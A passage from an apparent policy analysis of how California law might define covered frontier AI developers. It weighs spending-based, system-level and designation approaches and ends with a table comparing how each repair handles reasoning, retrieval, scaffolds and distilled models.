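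Supporters can fairly answer that the Commission would need to use this power on only a few models a year. It could also reduce the uncertainty by publishing the test scores and user numbers that would lead it to investigate. Its compute threshold would still handle most cases automatically.

California chose not to give officials much discretion. An earlier version of Senate Bill 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly analysis. Other Californian proposals gave officials control over a compute threshold rather than over individual models. The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, as recorded in AGORA, would have had a state agency set the threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, provided that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.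 The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would let a commission adjust its threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers can plan around a published threshold more easily than around case-by-case decisions, but updating it helps mainly with algorithmic progress, since no training threshold measures the capability a scaffold adds.

### Duties on the company

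Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law based on the size of the company. The duties would begin when a developer's yearly spending on AI research or on computing power passes a set amount. They compare this with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. Lawmakers can regulate the company without writing a new definition for every product.

The main example offered for a spending-based rule is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o1 in 2024. It almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train, yet it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. A compute threshold at that level would have missed it, but a rule based on developers' spending would have covered it automatically because OpenAI was one of the largest developers.

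This repair works well against substitution inside a large company, because the company has the same duties whether it puts capability into a large model, a distilled student, a scaffold or longer reasoning. Its duties can also apply to a teacher model that never reaches customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look at risks that don't belong to any single model, such as the theft of secret training methods or an employee sabotaging internal safety systems. A company-wide duty to report incidents would also cover those involving Anthropic's smaller Claude models, which California's current duty leaves out.

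Spending is fairly easy to verify, because companies keep accounts and auditors already check them. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether salaries, rented chips, or a data centre that also serves customers count as spending on AI research. A company might split itself up to stay below the limit, but lawmakers can require the parts' spending to be added together, as California does when it includes affiliates in a company's revenue. Foreign companies' accounts would be harder to check.

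Some proposed laws already use tests of company size or spending. The Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. California's proposed ballot initiative lists several measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, yearly AI research spending above $500 million and more than 500 AI employees. It combines them with a test of whether the company's systems have frontier capabilities.

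Small companies are the main gap. A start-up that spent $20 million in a year, including $6 million to train the example model on the outputs of a downloadable teacher, would be far below Michigan's limit. The gap would also grow as training costs fall. If the compute required to train a model to a given level falls sixfold a year and chip performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, the cost falls about ninefold a year. A capability that takes a $100 million training run now would take about $11 million next year and about $1.3 million the year after.

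A spending test would not cover outside scaffold builders either. The security team from the earlier example trains nothing and spends very little. If it builds an agent that can break into other companies' servers, neither the team nor a small developer that supplied the model would have any duties under the test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would answer that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that only five to ten American companies build them. They want to learn about new dangers where they first appear. They don't want regulation of companies to replace every other kind, and they note that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Their answer is convincing if the purpose is early warning, but it doesn't help much when a start-up reproduces last year's dangerous capability for a few million dollars.

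A law could cover a developer if either its spending or one of its models passed a threshold. This would cover large companies' small models as well as a small company's unusually large one. A small company with a small model and a good scaffold would still be exempt, and any rule that covered it would also cover a great many harmless start-ups.

### Duties on the whole system

Lawmakers could instead regulate the finished agent, including its model, tools, stored documents and software. A rule based on what the agent can do would apply whether the capability came from training or was added later.

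Rules on agents would be hard to apply widely because thousands of companies and hobbyists build them, and many change them every week. A regulator can inspect a commercial product, but it won't see a private agent that runs a downloaded model on a home computer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, because they discourage ordinary businesses from adopting AI. A narrower law might cover only agents sold for high-risk work, such as finding software flaws, but a general agent with the right tools could often do the same work.

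Responsibility is also hard to divide. AGORA's text of Senate Bill 53 excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. A developer could argue that the scaffold made the attack possible, while the scaffold's builder could blame the model. A system law would have to assign specific duties to each, perhaps requiring the developer to share test results and the builder to test the finished agent.

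### What California is considering

California is running two reviews, and only one concerns the definition of a frontier model. The recommendations published on 18 November 2026 come from the review Governor Newsom ordered after the summer's AI break-ins. According to the Governor's summary, the state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The summary contains no new definition of a frontier model and no new compute threshold.

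The words "all AI companies" could matter more than a new number. Taken literally, they would impose baseline duties on the example model's developer despite its small training run, and perhaps on a company that only builds scaffolds. But the same announcement refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", so legislators would probably still need a way to decide which models require the most expensive testing, and they could easily use a compute threshold again.

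The Department of Technology is responsible for the definition, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department considers only public comments it received before 1 June 2026, which was before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. It must also consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where it fits the act's purposes.

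The department's criteria favour a simple number that developers can calculate early. Compute, revenue and spending thresholds do well by that standard. Capability tests and designation do badly, although they deal better with scaffolds. If the department gives certainty the most weight, it may well recommend a lower compute threshold, which would leave the problem of scaffolds mostly unsolved.

OpenAI's request to amend Senate Bill 53 focuses on development rather than the compute threshold. *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives two examples of what OpenAI wants developers to do: monitor models at the frontier of capability for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. A duty based on "frontier of capability" could cover an advanced model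 trained with less than 10^26 operations, but not if legislators kept the act's current definition of a frontier model.

In early December, California's attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill that would set what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits" for AI development. Its effect on substitution will depend on how it defines the companies it covers. A speed limit that applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations would give developers a strong new reason to improve smaller models in other ways.

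In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues describe which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make to implement Senate Bill 53. They also call for a stronger system of independent evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. Both would help with models whose training compute is a poor guide to their capability, provided that the duties apply to those models.

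None of this is likely to take effect soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But Moses notes that Californian bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028. At the sixfold rate, the training compute needed for today's frontier capabilities will have fallen by a factor of about seven by then.

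### The repairs compared

The table shows whether each repair still works when a developer uses a particular substitute. "Margin only" means the repair works until the substitute's gain exceeds the amount by which lawmakers cut the threshold.

| Repair | Long reasoning | Retrieval | Scaffold | Distilled student | Main cost in certainty or reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Margin only | Margin only | Margin only | Margin only | Covers more small projects and needs repeated cuts |
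| Counting the teacher's training | No | No | No | Yes, if the teacher's compute is known | Totals are hard to calculate and check |
| Lower threshold for reasoning models | Yes | No | No | Only if the student reasons at length | Hard to define, and may soon cover nearly every model |
| Threshold on inference | On hosted services | No | On hosted services, if it uses many tokens | No | Intrudes on privacy, and users can split tasks |
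| Tests with the scaffold attached | Yes, with a large enough budget | Yes | Yes, for scaffolds like those tested | Yes | No answer before training, and tests can miss capabilities |
| Designation by a regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slow and hard to predict, and may miss models behind the frontier |
| Duties on the company | In large companies | In large companies | Only if a large company builds it | In large companies | Misses small developers and outside scaffold builders |
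| Duties on the whole system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covers a great many builders but can't reach private use |
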